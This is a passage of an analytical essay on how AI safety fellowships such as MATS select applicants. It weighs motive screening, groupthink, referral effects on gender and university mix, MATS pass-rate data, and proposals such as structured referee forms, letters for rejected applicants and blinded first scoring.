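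MATS could reply that its only stated goal is to reduce catastrophic risks, so it may reasonably prefer people who share its priorities. That is a fair answer, but it makes the score a measure of agreement with MATS. Whether high scorers also do better research is a separate question, which the analysis could not test because it predates any mentor ratings of the summer 2026 cohort.

Earlier cohorts offer a little evidence about motive. Motivation to work on AI safety was one of the four central review scores that together accounted for about 18% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the cohort before summer 2026. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives 16% for the cohort before that, but no separate figure for motivation, which could have contributed a large part of either figure or none of it.

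Even a separate figure would be hard to interpret, because mentors' ratings include a mark for "mission alignment", and a motivation score that predicted the average might only be predicting that mark. The marks are also correlated, and MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that mission alignment contributed to the single factor behind them nearly as much as research execution did. If mentors can't easily distinguish a fellow's motives from her competence after weeks of working with her, a reviewer with an application form is unlikely to do better.

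### Why a program might select on motive anyway

A fellow who loses interest in safety has used up scarce mentoring and may take the skills into capabilities work, which makes AI more powerful.

Some trainees do go into capabilities work. In 2023 an organizer who had run student groups at Stanford and MIT published *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" stands for community building). One commenter knew people from AI safety groups who "couldn't or wouldn't" find safety jobs and ended up in capabilities. Another had heard participants in SERI MATS joke that they would have to do the same. The organizer guessed that university groups produced about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers. One reader said they would be surprised if the share were that low, but nobody had data.

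How much this matters depends on how much harm a capabilities researcher does. The organizer thought recruiting for safety might be worthwhile even if it produced more than ten capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, because so many people were already rushing into AI. On that view, one more capabilities researcher undoes at most a tenth of what a safety researcher achieves.

The trade-off can be worked through with invented numbers. Suppose a program trains 100 people, of whom 80 go into safety and 20 into capabilities. Testing applicants' motives would change this to 90 and 10, but the program would have to turn down some better researchers. Count the work of an average safety researcher chosen without the test as 1, and let each capabilities researcher undo an amount h. If q is the average value of a safety researcher chosen with the test, the program gains from testing when

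90q − 10h > 80 − 20h, or q > (80 − 10h)/90

If h is 0.1, q must be above 0.88, so testing is worthwhile if it lowers the quality of research by less than about 12%. If h is zero, the limit is 11%. Almost all of the benefit comes from not wasting places, and the harm done by people who leave matters little unless one thinks capabilities work is far more damaging. If h is 1, the program could accept a 22% loss of quality.

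The calculation assumes that a motive test keeps more people in the field, but no program seems to have shown this. Most of the 123 former fellows who answered the survey in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* worked at AI safety organizations. *Where do AI safety fellows go?* found that the average fellowship kept people in the field at about the same rate as MATS. Both sources probably miss many of those who left, but if nearly everyone does stay, a motive test can't raise retention much.

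People may also stay in AI safety for reasons unrelated to how they felt when they applied. The MATS alumni said the program had helped them mainly through connections and a stronger résumé, and less by developing their skills. Someone who arrived merely curious but left with a dozen friends at safety organizations has good reasons to take a job at one.

### Whether commitment has to come from EA

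The organizer mainly argued that recruiters could find committed and capable people without going through EA. MIT's groups did about as much outreach for AI safety as for EA, but received around five times as many applications for the AI safety activities. About two dozen of the students in those activities had done very well in international competitions or had significant research experience. Very few of these students took part in the EA activities. A commenter at Carnegie Mellon had also seen little overlap between attendees of the two kinds of event.

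The organizer added that many people already working full time on catastrophic AI risk, perhaps most, were not motivated mainly by concern for all people, including future ones. A reader asked what could motivate them other than fear for themselves or their families. That fear would be enough, because an engineer who wants her children to survive has as much reason to prevent a catastrophe as someone who worries about future generations, and she may be just as unwilling to take a job that makes one more likely.

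Sign-ups at a student group show who is interested, but they are weak evidence of who will do useful research. The organizer acknowledged this, and also that EA groups had a longer record, that strong ethical commitments might matter more for lasting career changes, and that many of the people likely to have the most impact had come to AI through EA. A program that ignored EA members because of the MIT figures would be making the opposite mistake.

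Some people who work in EA careers advice want the field to keep EA's ideas. They argue that nobody has a settled plan yet for making advanced AI go well, so people working on it have to keep asking what would help and be ready to change course. They also expect money, politics and hype to pull people in the field towards other goals, and think an openly moral community can help them resist. The organizer believed that AI safety groups could teach much of this themselves, but admitted that they had put less emphasis on careful reasoning than EA groups had, and that doing so felt "slightly unnatural".

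This reasoning has some merit, especially while the field's priorities are changing so quickly. But it supports choosing people who rethink their plans when the evidence changes, and EA membership is a poor test of that, because members may have reached their views after years of argument or adopted them from friends in a single term.

### What shared views can cost

The best-known warning about choosing people for their agreement is Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, which draws on her experience in the movement from 2015 to 2020. She accepts that like-minded groups get more done in the short run, because members don't have to keep defending basics such as the scientific method. But she worries about assumptions that members hold without noticing, or know to be debatable but never examine. If everyone in a group shares such an assumption, nobody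 is likely to point it out.

Cremer describes how this could get worse over time. Members welcome small disagreements, which reassure everyone that the group is open to criticism, but someone who questions a basic belief risks seeming not to understand it. Leaders fund and hire people who think as they do, and those who feel out of place leave or never join. Members also trust each other's judgement more than that of outside experts, so they consider outside criticism only if an insider finds it plausible.

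Cremer's evidence is thin, as she says herself. Her main figures come from surveys of ethical views. In 2019, 81% of EA respondents favoured consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. Cremer allows that the effective altruists may be right. They might also have read the same books, or joined because they already agreed. She had seen the pattern but didn't know how common it was. She was also writing about EA in general, years before today's large fellowships.

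The mechanism is still sound, and its effect can be strong. Suppose five researchers each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a line of research is a dead end. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If they all learned the same assumptions from the same sources and so make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no more often than one person. Now suppose that selecting for agreement also brings in better-informed people, who are each right 80% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the group will be right 80% of the time, which is still less often than the five independent researchers.

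Researchers' views are neither identical nor fully independent, since even close friends disagree about something. Independent views help only if the group listens to the people who hold them. But a program that judges applicants one at a time will miss the drawback of admitting people who think alike, because it appears only when the fellows are considered together.

Shared errors may already be causing trouble in AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose researchers and funders live and work in the same few places, often as friends, housemates or partners, and can therefore mistake groupthink for truth. (Transformer, which covers AI, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field.) The article's most concrete example is mechanistic interpretability, the subject Neel Nanda's fellows work on. Researchers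 in natural language processing, an older field that studies how computers handle language, have complained that newcomers to interpretability don't engage with mainstream venues and tend to reinvent existing methods.

The article also shows that a group can become closed without testing anyone's beliefs. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that an unknown applicant has to be vetted, whereas with "someone I already know, it's just so much easier". He was trying to save time, but if his acquaintances share his views, his team will too.

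Other researchers can catch shared errors by checking results, but this doesn't seem to happen much. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did, however, discuss their own limitations seriously.

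### The distance from neighbouring fields

If programs favour people who share their outlook, AI safety should have weak ties to other fields that study harm from AI. The closest of these is AI ethics, which mainly studies present problems such as discrimination. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers in the set.

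Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, compared with about 50% if authors from two groups of these sizes were paired at random. More than 85% of the connections between the two fields came from 5% of the papers. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 90.7%.

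The 83.1% may overstate the divide. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of these authors as "mixed" because their papers used terms from both fields. The separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) combine to give exactly 83.1% if every collaboration falls within or between just two groups. The calculation therefore seems either to assign each mixed author to one side or to leave them all out, which would omit the people most likely to connect the fields.

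Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than governance researchers or those studying AI in its social setting, and they placed less value on research with human participants. For current, high-risk problems, those studying AI in its social setting rated such research 0.74 points more useful than other methods. The technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller.

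Bo and colleagues write that AI safety fellowships train junior researchers effectively but "currently reflect the field's methodological insularity". This remark appears in their discussion of the results and isn't based on data about fellowships. They also cite earlier scholars who criticized the field's ties to EA and rationalism for making it ideologically uniform and shutting out other voices. Everyone on Bo's team does research with human participants, and they acknowledge that the people who agreed to be interviewed were probably sympathetic to such research.

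None of this work measures admissions. Roytburg and Miller counted papers, Bo and colleagues asked about methods and collaboration, and Transformer relied on interviews and examples. Researchers mostly write with people who work on the same problem, so safety and ethics researchers would form separate groups on a map of co-authors even if no fellowship considered applicants' views.

Admissions could still widen the gap. A mentor who builds automated tests of AI models will probably prefer applicants who can help build the tests to an anthropologist who wants to interview the models' users, even if the mentor has no opinion about EA. Some fellows later become mentors and choose in the same way. If a few hundred authors do connect the two fields, a program that turned away even a handful of people capable of doing the same could do more damage than one would expect from so few rejections. The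 field's makeup by gender and background raises related questions, but a group with varied backgrounds can still share an assumption.

### Applicants who learn the expected answer

Selecting on stated views also becomes less reliable as more applicants learn which views are preferred. Anyone who knows the expected order can rank five risks correctly, whereas a published paper is hard to fake. Applicants can learn the field's priorities from its forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions, or from a single message from a friend who applied the year before.

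Suppose 30% of a program's applicants have the motives it wants. Of these applicants, 80% give the expected order, and so do 20% of the rest. Among applicants who give that order, 63% have the right motives, so the question is quite useful. The next year, half of the applicants who lack those motives and would have answered differently learn which order is expected. Only 36% of those who give it then have the right motives, hardly more than the 30% the program would get if it ignored the answers.

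Many of these applicants wouldn't be lying in any serious sense. People adjust what they show to those who have power over them. One doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about doing this for years. The student's adviser cared mainly about improving benchmark results, so the student planned to slip in the social questions that seemed important while "on the surface making it still look like an AI research PhD". An applicant who thinks unfair decisions deserve more attention could do much the same on a fellowship form, and the program would never learn that it had admitted someone who disagreed.

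MATS recommends keeping the risk-ranking score because it is an effective screen that takes little effort, but warns reviewers not to "blindly trust" it. So far the score has been effective only at predicting which applicants streams would choose. If the expected order becomes widely known among people with friends in the field, the score will increasingly favor those people. Applicants like Marta's colleague, who answer honestly and have nobody to tell them what the program hopes to hear, are the most likely to lose out.

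## Whether referrals keep the field's makeup the same

An applicant can learn how a program ranks risks in an afternoon, but getting to know the people who run it takes much longer. A product designer who builds AI tools to help animals described her attempt in a 2026 essay, "The Cost of a Closed Loop", which she reposted on the EA Forum as *Is EA's AI safety work leaving impact on the table*. She had entered the field through a hackathon for animal advocates, which led to a fellowship and then to a product of her own. After that, she was mostly rejected. One organization turned her down three times in nine months, yet it described her product in its fundraising material and asked whether she would volunteer as a graphic designer. She kept seeing "the same names and faces, first as fellows, then facilitators, then founders".

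This is one person's account. She used a pseudonym and named no organizations, so outsiders can't check what happened or ask for the other side. An organization can admire a product and still have no place for a designer among its fellows. But one program reversed its rejection right after she asked for feedback and never explained why, so its first decision may not have been careful.

She also counted women. The organization that had used her product listed two women among its 12 fellows, and another, which had rejected her for a design job, listed two among its 31 technical staff. She compares both with EA, which was 71% male in one survey. In random draws from a group with that makeup, two or fewer of 12 people would be women about 28% of the time, so the first count could easily be chance. Two or fewer women among 31 would happen only about once in 450 draws. However, technical staff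 don't come from EA at large. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that close to 20% of computer science faculty at American universities that grant doctorates are women. With a pool like that, two or fewer women among 31 would happen about 4% of the time. She also looked at only two organizations, both of which had rejected her, so they are a poor sample of the field.

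Her main argument is more general. She argues that if three out of four people refer candidates of their own gender, referral-based selection in a movement that is already 70% male produces a closed loop of mostly men who vouch for and fund one another.

### Working out the puzzle

Suppose a group of 70 men and 30 women each refer one person, and three quarters of everyone's referrals are of their own gender. On average, the men refer 52.5 men and the women refer 7.5, so the new group is 60% male. If its members refer people in the same way, the next group is 55% male and the one after that 52.5%, with the share continuing to approach 50%. With the designer's own figures, referrals would therefore gradually reduce the gender imbalance.

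The result changes if men and women differ in how often they refer people of their own gender. Suppose 85% of the people men refer are men, while 52% of the people women refer are women. In a group that is 70% male, about 75% of all referrals still go to someone of the referrer's own gender. But 74% of the people referred are men, and after a few rounds the group settles at about 76% male.

A general rule covers both cases. Let *m* be the share of men's referrals who are men, *w* the share of women's referrals who are women, and *p* the share of the group who are men. The next group's male share is

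pm + (1 − p)(1 − w)

The share stops changing when this equals *p*, which happens when men bring in as many women as women bring in men:

p(1 − m) = (1 − p)(1 − w), so p = (1 − w)/(2 − m − w)

If *m* and *w* are equal, *p* is one half, no matter how strongly people prefer their own gender or how lopsided the group was at the start. The only exception is a group in which nobody ever refers someone of the other gender. Rubineau and Fernandez (2015) derived the same rule for workplaces in *Tipping points* and concluded that referrals alone are more likely to even out a job's gender mix than to make it more lopsided.

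A strong preference slows the change. Each round multiplies the distance from the final share by *m* + *w* − 1. If everyone refers their own gender 95% of the time, a group that is 70% male is still 68% male after one round and takes seven rounds to fall below 60%. A program that admits two cohorts a year would take three and a half years.

The rule assumes that all applicants come through referrals and are admitted. If half of each intake instead comes from an advertisement that draws 70% men, and the other half from referrals with the 75% rate, the group settles at about 63% male. In this case the referrals lower the male share, because the advertisement alone would keep it at 70%.

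### Where the 75% comes from

The figure probably comes from a field study at a Swedish business school. Hederos and Sandberg (2022), in *Gender homophily in job referrals*, report that "almost three out of four students" referred someone of their own gender, nearly the same wording as in the designer's puzzle. In 2015 the researchers showed 454 students an advertisement for a part-time job at a public relations and media company and asked each to refer a fellow student. Students would receive 5,000 kronor if their candidate got the job. The students also listed five friends they often spent time with at the school.

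Both men and women tended to name people of their own gender. The makeup of their friendships seemed to be an important reason for this, but differences in how they valued men's and women's skills did not. The Swedish result therefore looks more like the first example than the second, because in the first the group drifts towards balance. However, the students were naming classmates for a junior job in a different industry, and we can't tell from an average of three out of four what men and women each do in AI safety.

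### What men and women did in Malawi

A hiring drive in Malawi produced a pattern much closer to the one the designer fears. In 2011, Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, put up posters in two cities to recruit survey interviewers. It tested 816 applicants, 38% of them women, and then offered each a fee to refer a friend or relative. A random draw decided whether an applicant had to name a man or a woman, or could choose (Beaman, Keleher and Magruder, 2016, *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?*).

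When applicants could choose, only 30% of the people they referred were women. Men referred men 77% of the time. Women referred women 43% of the time, close to women's share of the people who answered the posters. Men who had to refer a woman were as likely to bring someone as men who had to refer a man, and the women they brought were as likely to qualify as the men, so the men knew suitable women.

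Paying more for good referrals did little to change how often men referred women. Some applicants received a fixed fee, and others received more if the person they referred did well on the test. Men named women 23% of the time for the fixed fee and 21% of the time when the fee depended on the test result. If the men had been passing over better-qualified women out of simple prejudice, the reward should have made them name more women. The best candidates came from men who had to name another man and earned more if he qualified. The men may have been better at judging other men, in which case a larger reward for quality could lead them to name even fewer women.

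Relying on women's referrals would not have solved the problem. Of the people women referred when they had a free choice, 43% qualified, compared with 53% of the people men referred, though this difference could be due to chance. About 18% of women's referrals were qualified women, compared with 11% of men's referrals and 19% of the people who answered the posters.

At Malawi's rates, a group that is 70% male would make referrals that are 71% male, so its makeup would stay about the same. The designer's conclusion can therefore be right even though it doesn't follow from her figure. The rates come from only 220 free choices, 87 of them by women, so the long-run male share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 80%.

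Beaman and colleagues also point out that they asked job applicants, not employees, for names. An applicant may avoid naming a strong rival. The researchers tested this by telling some applicants that they had to beat other applicants to qualify, and telling others that they only had to reach a fixed score. Applicants who had to compete didn't name weaker people, but the estimates were imprecise. Malawi also differs from Berkeley or London in many ways, including how many women finish secondary school.

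In a laboratory experiment reported in *Gender Bias in Job Referrals*, people chose from networks with equal numbers of men and women. Women favoured women, while men paid little attention to gender. Together with the Swedish friendships, this suggests that men often name men because they see men most often. Beaman and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that applicants tell the next person they meet.

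### Comparing four workplaces

Rubineau and Fernandez (2013), in *Missing Links*, collected referral rates from three American employers: a large bank's call centre, a manufacturing firm and a high-tech firm. The table adds Malawi and applies the rule to each. The two right-hand columns show the male share that referrals alone would eventually produce and the male share among people who applied without a referral.

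| Employer | Men among men's referrals | Women among women's referrals | Long-run male share from referrals | Male share of other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey work, Malawi | 77% | 43% | 71% | 62% |
| High-tech firm | 74% | 49% | 66% | 63% |
| Manufacturing firm | 56% | 68% | 42% | 43% |
| Call centre | 44% | 75% | 31% | 35% |

In all four, referrals would lead to roughly the same mix of people as applied without them, with any existing imbalance slightly larger. At the call centre, even the men referred mostly women. People who hear of a job from a friend still decide for themselves whether they want it, and the things that put women off one job and men off another are the same whoever mentions it. In Rubineau and Fernandez's model, same-gender referrals can magnify even a slight imbalance of this kind.

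The high-tech firm is the closest of the four to a safety program. At its rates, a group that is 70% male would produce referrals that are 67% male, so referrals would make the group slightly less male, but not as much as open applications would. None of the rates that Rubineau and Fernandez knew of reached 80%, so the 85% in the second example above is probably too high. These projections also assume that the rates stay fixed, but men would presumably meet and refer more women as more women joined the field.

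### Whose referrals count

The discussion so far assumes that everyone refers equally often. If men refer more, their choice of whom to refer has more influence on the group's makeup. Suppose men and women each refer their own gender 75% of the time, but men make twice as many referrals each. A group that starts at 70% male then settles at 64% male instead of 50%. To keep it at 70%, men would have to refer nearly four times as often as women. No such gap appeared at the employers for which Rubineau and Fernandez give figures. At the call centre, 25.7% of women and 21.4% of men referred at least one applicant, and at the manufacturing firm the rates were almost equal.

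The call centre had a larger difference in referral rates between people who had been referred themselves and people who had not. Among customer service staff, about 25% of those who had been referred went on to refer somebody, compared with 6% of the others. If fellows behave similarly, those who got in through friends will make most of the next referrals. People like Marta, who know nobody in the field, would then have fewer chances to hear of a program, even if the gender mix were even.

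The designer's phrase about fellows who become facilitators and then founders suggests a stronger version of her argument. In the puzzle, newcomers immediately become the next referrers. In a safety program, a mentor's recommendation counts for much more than a new fellow's, and mentors stay for years. Suppose the people whose recommendations count are 85% male and refer their own gender 75% of the time. About 68% of the people they refer each year will be men, and that share won't change while the same people are making the referrals, however many women join as fellows.

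Some evidence suggests that the effect of referrals depends on seniority. Fernandez and Rubineau (2019), in *Network Recruitment and the Glass Ceiling*, used personnel records from two companies and found that referrals reduced gender segregation overall but put women at a greater disadvantage at higher levels. If AI safety is similar, referrals could be bringing women into introductory courses while keeping them out of the positions from which programs choose fellows.

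The kind of work may also affect how much referrals disadvantage women. *Job Market Inequality* reports that firms rely more on referrals when they can't easily monitor an employee's work, and that women then get fewer interviews and offers because their referral networks are weaker. Research is hard to monitor, especially for a mentor who sees a fellow for an hour a week. A woman with fewer contacts has fewer people who could refer her, even if nobody prefers their own gender.

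### Women and men at MATS

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* offers the best check on whether women fare worse once they have applied. For the last four cohorts in its data, it gives the number of men, women and non-binary people who applied and the number who passed the mentors' bar, which appears to mean roughly the same as being ranked. For the two earlier cohorts, the analysis had to use a substitute measure.

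| Cohort | Applicants with recorded gender | Women among them | Men who passed | Women who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 517 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Eighth | 845 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| Ninth | 700 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
| Tenth (summer 2026) | 1,373 | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Women passed more often than men in two cohorts and less often in the other two. In summer 2026, the 95% interval ran from 6.7% to 10.2% for men and from 4.9% to 9.8% for women, so the difference could easily be chance. Across all four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women passed. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 2.4 percentage points in men's favour to 1.6 points in women's. (Seven of the 70 non-binary applicants passed, too few to support any conclusion.)

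Women made up far less than half of the applicants in every cohort, and this affects who becomes a fellow much more than the difference in pass rates does. Of the 106 men and women who passed in summer 2026, 28% were women. If women had passed at the same rate as men, about six more would have passed and the share would have been 32%. If half of the applicants had been women and pass rates had not changed, the share would have been 46%. With the actual pool, women would have had to pass at more than twice men's rate to make up half of those who passed.

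Women's share of applicants has also risen, from 24% to 31%, which is more than chance would explain. Among applicants whose gender was recorded, the number of women more than tripled while the number of men grew about two and a half times. This would not have happened if applicants came only through referrals that reproduced the field's existing makeup. But MATS can't say whether the program caused the change, and its tables don't separate people who came through a friend from people who saw an advertisement. Word of mouth may have brought in more women, or it may have slowed a rise that had other causes.

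The missing data could also change this result. Going by MATS's applicant totals, between 38% and 46% of each cohort's applicants have no recorded gender. If 41% of those missing from the seventh cohort were women, and those missing from the tenth had the same makeup as the people who answered, the women's share would not have risen. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but people who expect their gender to count against them may be less willing to state it, and their willingness may have changed as the form changed.

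Equal pass rates also don't prove equal treatment, because people choose whether to apply. Suppose 8% of the men who apply are good enough for a place, but 12% of the women are, because women expect a colder reception and only the stronger ones apply. A program that passes 8% of each group would turn away at least a third of the qualified women who applied. Equal rates could also result from favoring women, if those who apply have less research experience on average and reviewers make allowances for it.

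The designer believes the first kind of error is common. She cites "prove-it-again" bias, in which employers judge men on their potential and women on what they have already delivered. MATS could look for this bias in the summer 2026 data by comparing men and women with the same composite score. If women needed a higher score to have the same chance of ranking, that would support her view, though the language model's grades could also be biased.

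In 2026, MATS moved to a central review that hid some information about applicants from reviewers. This provided another test of whether knowing who applicants were had affected decisions. The gap between men and women didn't change by more than chance could explain, but only 21 women passed in one cohort and 30 in the next, so a moderate effect would have been hard to detect.

### Country, university and class

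Gender is the easiest part of the field's makeup to study because programs ask about it. MATS also records race, but says those results are harder to interpret because many groups are small and much of the data for the ninth cohort is missing. Its tables on the applicant pool cover education levels but not applicants' countries, universities or family backgrounds.

The education figures don't show whether the share of applicants with a doctorate fell between the ninth and tenth cohorts. The reported share drops from 28% to 8%, but the tenth cohort's percentages add up to only 75%, whereas those for earlier cohorts add up to nearly 100%. If everyone in the missing 25% had a doctorate, the share would have risen to 33%.

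The closest evidence on university and family background comes from computer science departments. Barnes and colleagues collected data on 5,670 faculty members in 178 departments and mapped who had written papers with whom. People at highly ranked departments tended to be near the centre of the network, linked to everyone else by short chains of coauthors. Women, members of racial minorities and people without a parent in a tenure-track academic job tended to be further out.

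This affects references as well as word of mouth. A student at a leading department is more likely to have a professor whose name a mentor recognizes, or who has coauthored a paper with someone the mentor knows. That can greatly change an applicant's chances without anyone intending a favour, as the earlier calculation with known and unknown referees showed. A famous department may also have stronger students, and Barnes and colleagues accept that academic prestige partly reflects real differences in merit.

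The result for parents is weaker evidence about class. It rests on 820 survey respondents, 133 of whom had a parent in a tenure-track job, and the children of surgeons and cleaners would both count as having no academic parent. Money probably matters in other ways. MATS pays and houses its fellows, but applicants often prepare through unpaid projects, which are easier to take on with savings or family support.

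Referrals may also be less likely to even out differences between universities than differences between genders. Suppose 60% of a program's fellows went to one of ten famous universities, and 85% of the people they refer did too. The other fellows met many of their AI safety contacts through the program itself, so only 45% of the people they refer come from outside the ten. In the next round, 73% of those referred come from the famous universities, and in the long run 79% do. These rates are invented, but it is plausible that the two groups' referrals would differ in this way. If Marta got into MATS, she would soon have friends from Stanford and Oxford to recommend, but few of those friends would ever meet her colleagues in Porto.

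## Ways to keep the information and limit the favouritism

Marta's supervisor in Porto isn't well known among safety researchers, but a program can ask him questions whose answers are useful even to people who don't know him. It can also have mentors judge her work before they learn who recommends her, and prevent mentors from deciding alone whether to admit a friend.

### Better questions for referees

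Programs can ask referees specific questions instead of relying on words like "excellent". A form could ask how many months the referee worked with the applicant, how often they met and which work the referee saw the applicant do. It could also ask how the applicant compares with the people the referee has supervised in the past five years, with options such as "the best one or two", "top quarter" or "about average", and how many people that group includes. Marta's supervisor might answer that he has met her weekly for two years and would put her in the top two of 15 analysts, which is useful even to a mentor who has never heard of him.

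The earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of how much a good form helps. In it, an applicant with an ability of 2 who also took a work test had a 67% chance of admission if the program knew her referee and 22% if it didn't. Suppose a good form halves the error in the unknown referee's reference, from 2 to 1. The program's estimate is then (reference + test)/3, and her chance with an unknown referee rises from 22% to 36%, still well below the 67% with a known one.

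Programs in other fields already use parts of such a form. In its *Letters of recommendation*, the Berlin School of Mind and Brain asks referees for its doctoral program how well they know a candidate and for how long. It requests the reference itself only if the candidate reaches the interview stage. McCall MacBain Scholars' *Reference Questions*, for a graduate scholarship, adds ratings from 1 to 5 on seven traits, including the "ability to learn from mistakes and failures". The form defines 5 only as the highest rating, so a generous referee can give it to almost everyone.

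Asking for more ratings may not produce more information. The four marks that MATS mentors give their fellows mostly rise and fall together, and a referee who likes Marta will probably rate her highly on all seven traits. If the referee is asked to describe one thing that went wrong and what she did about it, general praise is harder to give. This question also takes longer to answer, which is a good reason to ask for references late, when fewer applicants remain.

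Referees can exaggerate on any form, but a program that keeps their answers can learn how much to discount them in general. If referees place 60% of applicants in their top quarter, for example, that rating is only weak evidence that an applicant is strong.

Mentors who have just spent three months with a fellow could fill in such a form better than most referees. Teichman's report for MATS, based on interviews with employers, proposes that mentors give departing fellows a structured evaluation of their research taste (the ability to pick promising questions and set priorities), execution speed, communication, independence and other qualities. Teichman intended it for employers, but mentors at another program could use it too.

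The evaluation would need to include the spread of marks that other fellows received. In the ratings MATS already collects, an average of 8.0 put a fellow in the top quarter of the eighth cohort but not of the ninth, where the top quarter began at 8.25. Mentors may also give higher marks once they know the marks will be used in job interviews. The evaluation helps only people who have already had a mentor, so it would help outsiders more if SPAR and other part-time online programs issued it too.

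### Letters for rejected applicants

In 2026 a MATS fellow who had earlier received several rejections proposed a way to help people who have never had a mentor in the field. A program that turns down a strong applicant would write a letter recommending her to other programs. The letter would describe her specific strengths and main weaknesses, explain why she was rejected, and suggest that other programs fast-track her. It would also include her application answers and the name of someone to contact. Programs would write these letters only for applicants they could honestly recommend.

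Suppose Marta reaches GovAI's final round and narrowly misses a place. MATS mentors don't know her supervisor, but they know GovAI, which has seen her do a work test. A reference letter from GovAI would give her a referee the mentors know, through a process that was open to applicants without connections.

The letters could also save time. MATS put 63 people on its waitlist in summer 2026. If each letter took half an hour to write and spared two other programs an hour of reviewing each, 63 letters would take MATS about 32 hours and save the others 126. Because the time saved would go to other programs, no program has much reason to go first. The fellow suspected that only large programs such as MATS, Astra and Anthropic's could make the letters normal practice.

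A letter might save applicants less time than expected. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an application for autumn 2026 that took 35 to 40 hours, only about six of them on the general application and tests. The rest went on essays for particular streams and preparing for an interview, which a letter wouldn't replace.

Weronika Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports that some rejected candidates already get an informal recommendation to another program. She suggests letting people who nearly got in skip to another program's second round, or keeping a shared database of promising rejected candidates. Many application forms, she notes, already ask for permission to share data. Informal recommendations probably go most often to applicants whom a staff member remembers or likes. A rule that everyone on the waitlist gets a letter would also include applicants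 without that connection.

The main danger is that other programs would repeat one program's mistake. Suppose a strong applicant has a 30% chance at each of three programs. If they judge her independently, she has a 66% chance of getting into at least one. If the second and third copy the first, she has a 30% chance. The proposed letters contain only recommendations, so they wouldn't be a blacklist, but once they are common, a mentor may take the lack of one as a bad sign.

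The autumn 2026 applicant's case shows why independent decisions can be valuable. Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and eight of nine MATS streams rejected this person, but the ninth stream, run by OpenAI's safety team, made an offer. The applicant had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and had scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, which seemed to be near the bottom of the scores people were posting online. We don't know whether the ninth stream was right to make the offer, but it would not have considered the applicant if it had relied on the others' decisions.

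A letter does less harm if it separates what the program observed from what it concluded. "She found the error in the data set within an hour" is useful to any mentor, whereas "not quite at our level" mostly passes on the program's judgment. It also helps to give the reason for rejection, because being turned down for lack of places is not evidence against the applicant. The receiving program can further limit the letter's influence by marking its own test before anyone reads the letter.

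### Judging the work first

The same order could apply to every reference. A mentor would score Marta's answers and work test without seeing her name or her referees' names. The mentor would then read the rest of the file and could change the score, but would have to write down why. The mentor would still get all the referees' information, but a famous name could not affect the first score. The program would also have a record of how often, and for whom, a reference changed a decision.

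Several studies of scientific peer review have found that hiding authors' identities reduces reviewers' preference for prestigious institutions, though results for race are mixed. Hiding identities works less well in a small field, where a mentor may recognize a project from a workshop. Neel Nanda, for example, already knows which trainee wrote which sprint report.

Smaller changes help too. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* concluded that one person should mark a given question for all applicants. It listed ERA's old method, marking each application from start to finish, among the mistakes of the 2023 round. A marker who sees only the answers to question three doesn't know that an applicant mentioned a friend in question one, so the mention can't raise the score of a weak answer.

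The US National Institutes of Health has made a similar change to its reviews of training and fellowship applications, but without hiding any information. It now puts more weight on the candidate's potential and training goals than on the reputation of the institution or of the sponsor, the senior scientist who would supervise the candidate (NIH, 2026).

MATS added some central review for the ninth cohort. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* describes the fully central review of summer 2026 as "partially-blinded", but the blinding didn't cover the streams' final choice, where a referee's name probably matters most. For winter 2027, MATS gives every applicant a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advance on the empirical track take further assessments before any mentor reads their file.

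The MATS analysis found no clear jump in mentors' ratings of fellows when central review began, but its table is slightly more encouraging. The average rating was 7.34 out of 10 in the seventh cohort, 7.16 in the eighth and 7.52 in the ninth, and the share of fellows rated at least 8 was 33%, 25% and 40%. The ninth cohort's average was about 0.3 points above that of the previous two combined. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, the true difference could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to a little over half a point.

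This test is weak evidence either way. Review was only partly centralised in the ninth cohort, and the tenth had no ratings when the analysis was published. Different mentors also rated different people.

Average ratings would also fail to reveal most favouritism. If a tenth of fellows got in through favours, and each was rated one point lower than the person they displaced would have been, ending the favours would raise the cohort's average by 0.1. That is less than the average varies by chance between cohorts.

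The MATS analysis instead recommends highlighting safety-organization referees to reviewers. It also recommends dropping the coding test, or giving it less weight, because the test predicted admission but not mentors' ratings. So far, the referee label has much the same record. There is less evidence against the label (59 fellows, compared with three cohorts for the test), and another part of the analysis tells MATS not to "over-weight it as a performance predictor". But a reviewer who sees the label before reading the work will find that advice hard to follow. If MATS shows the label at all, it should do so after the mentor has recorded a score.

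### Declaring ties

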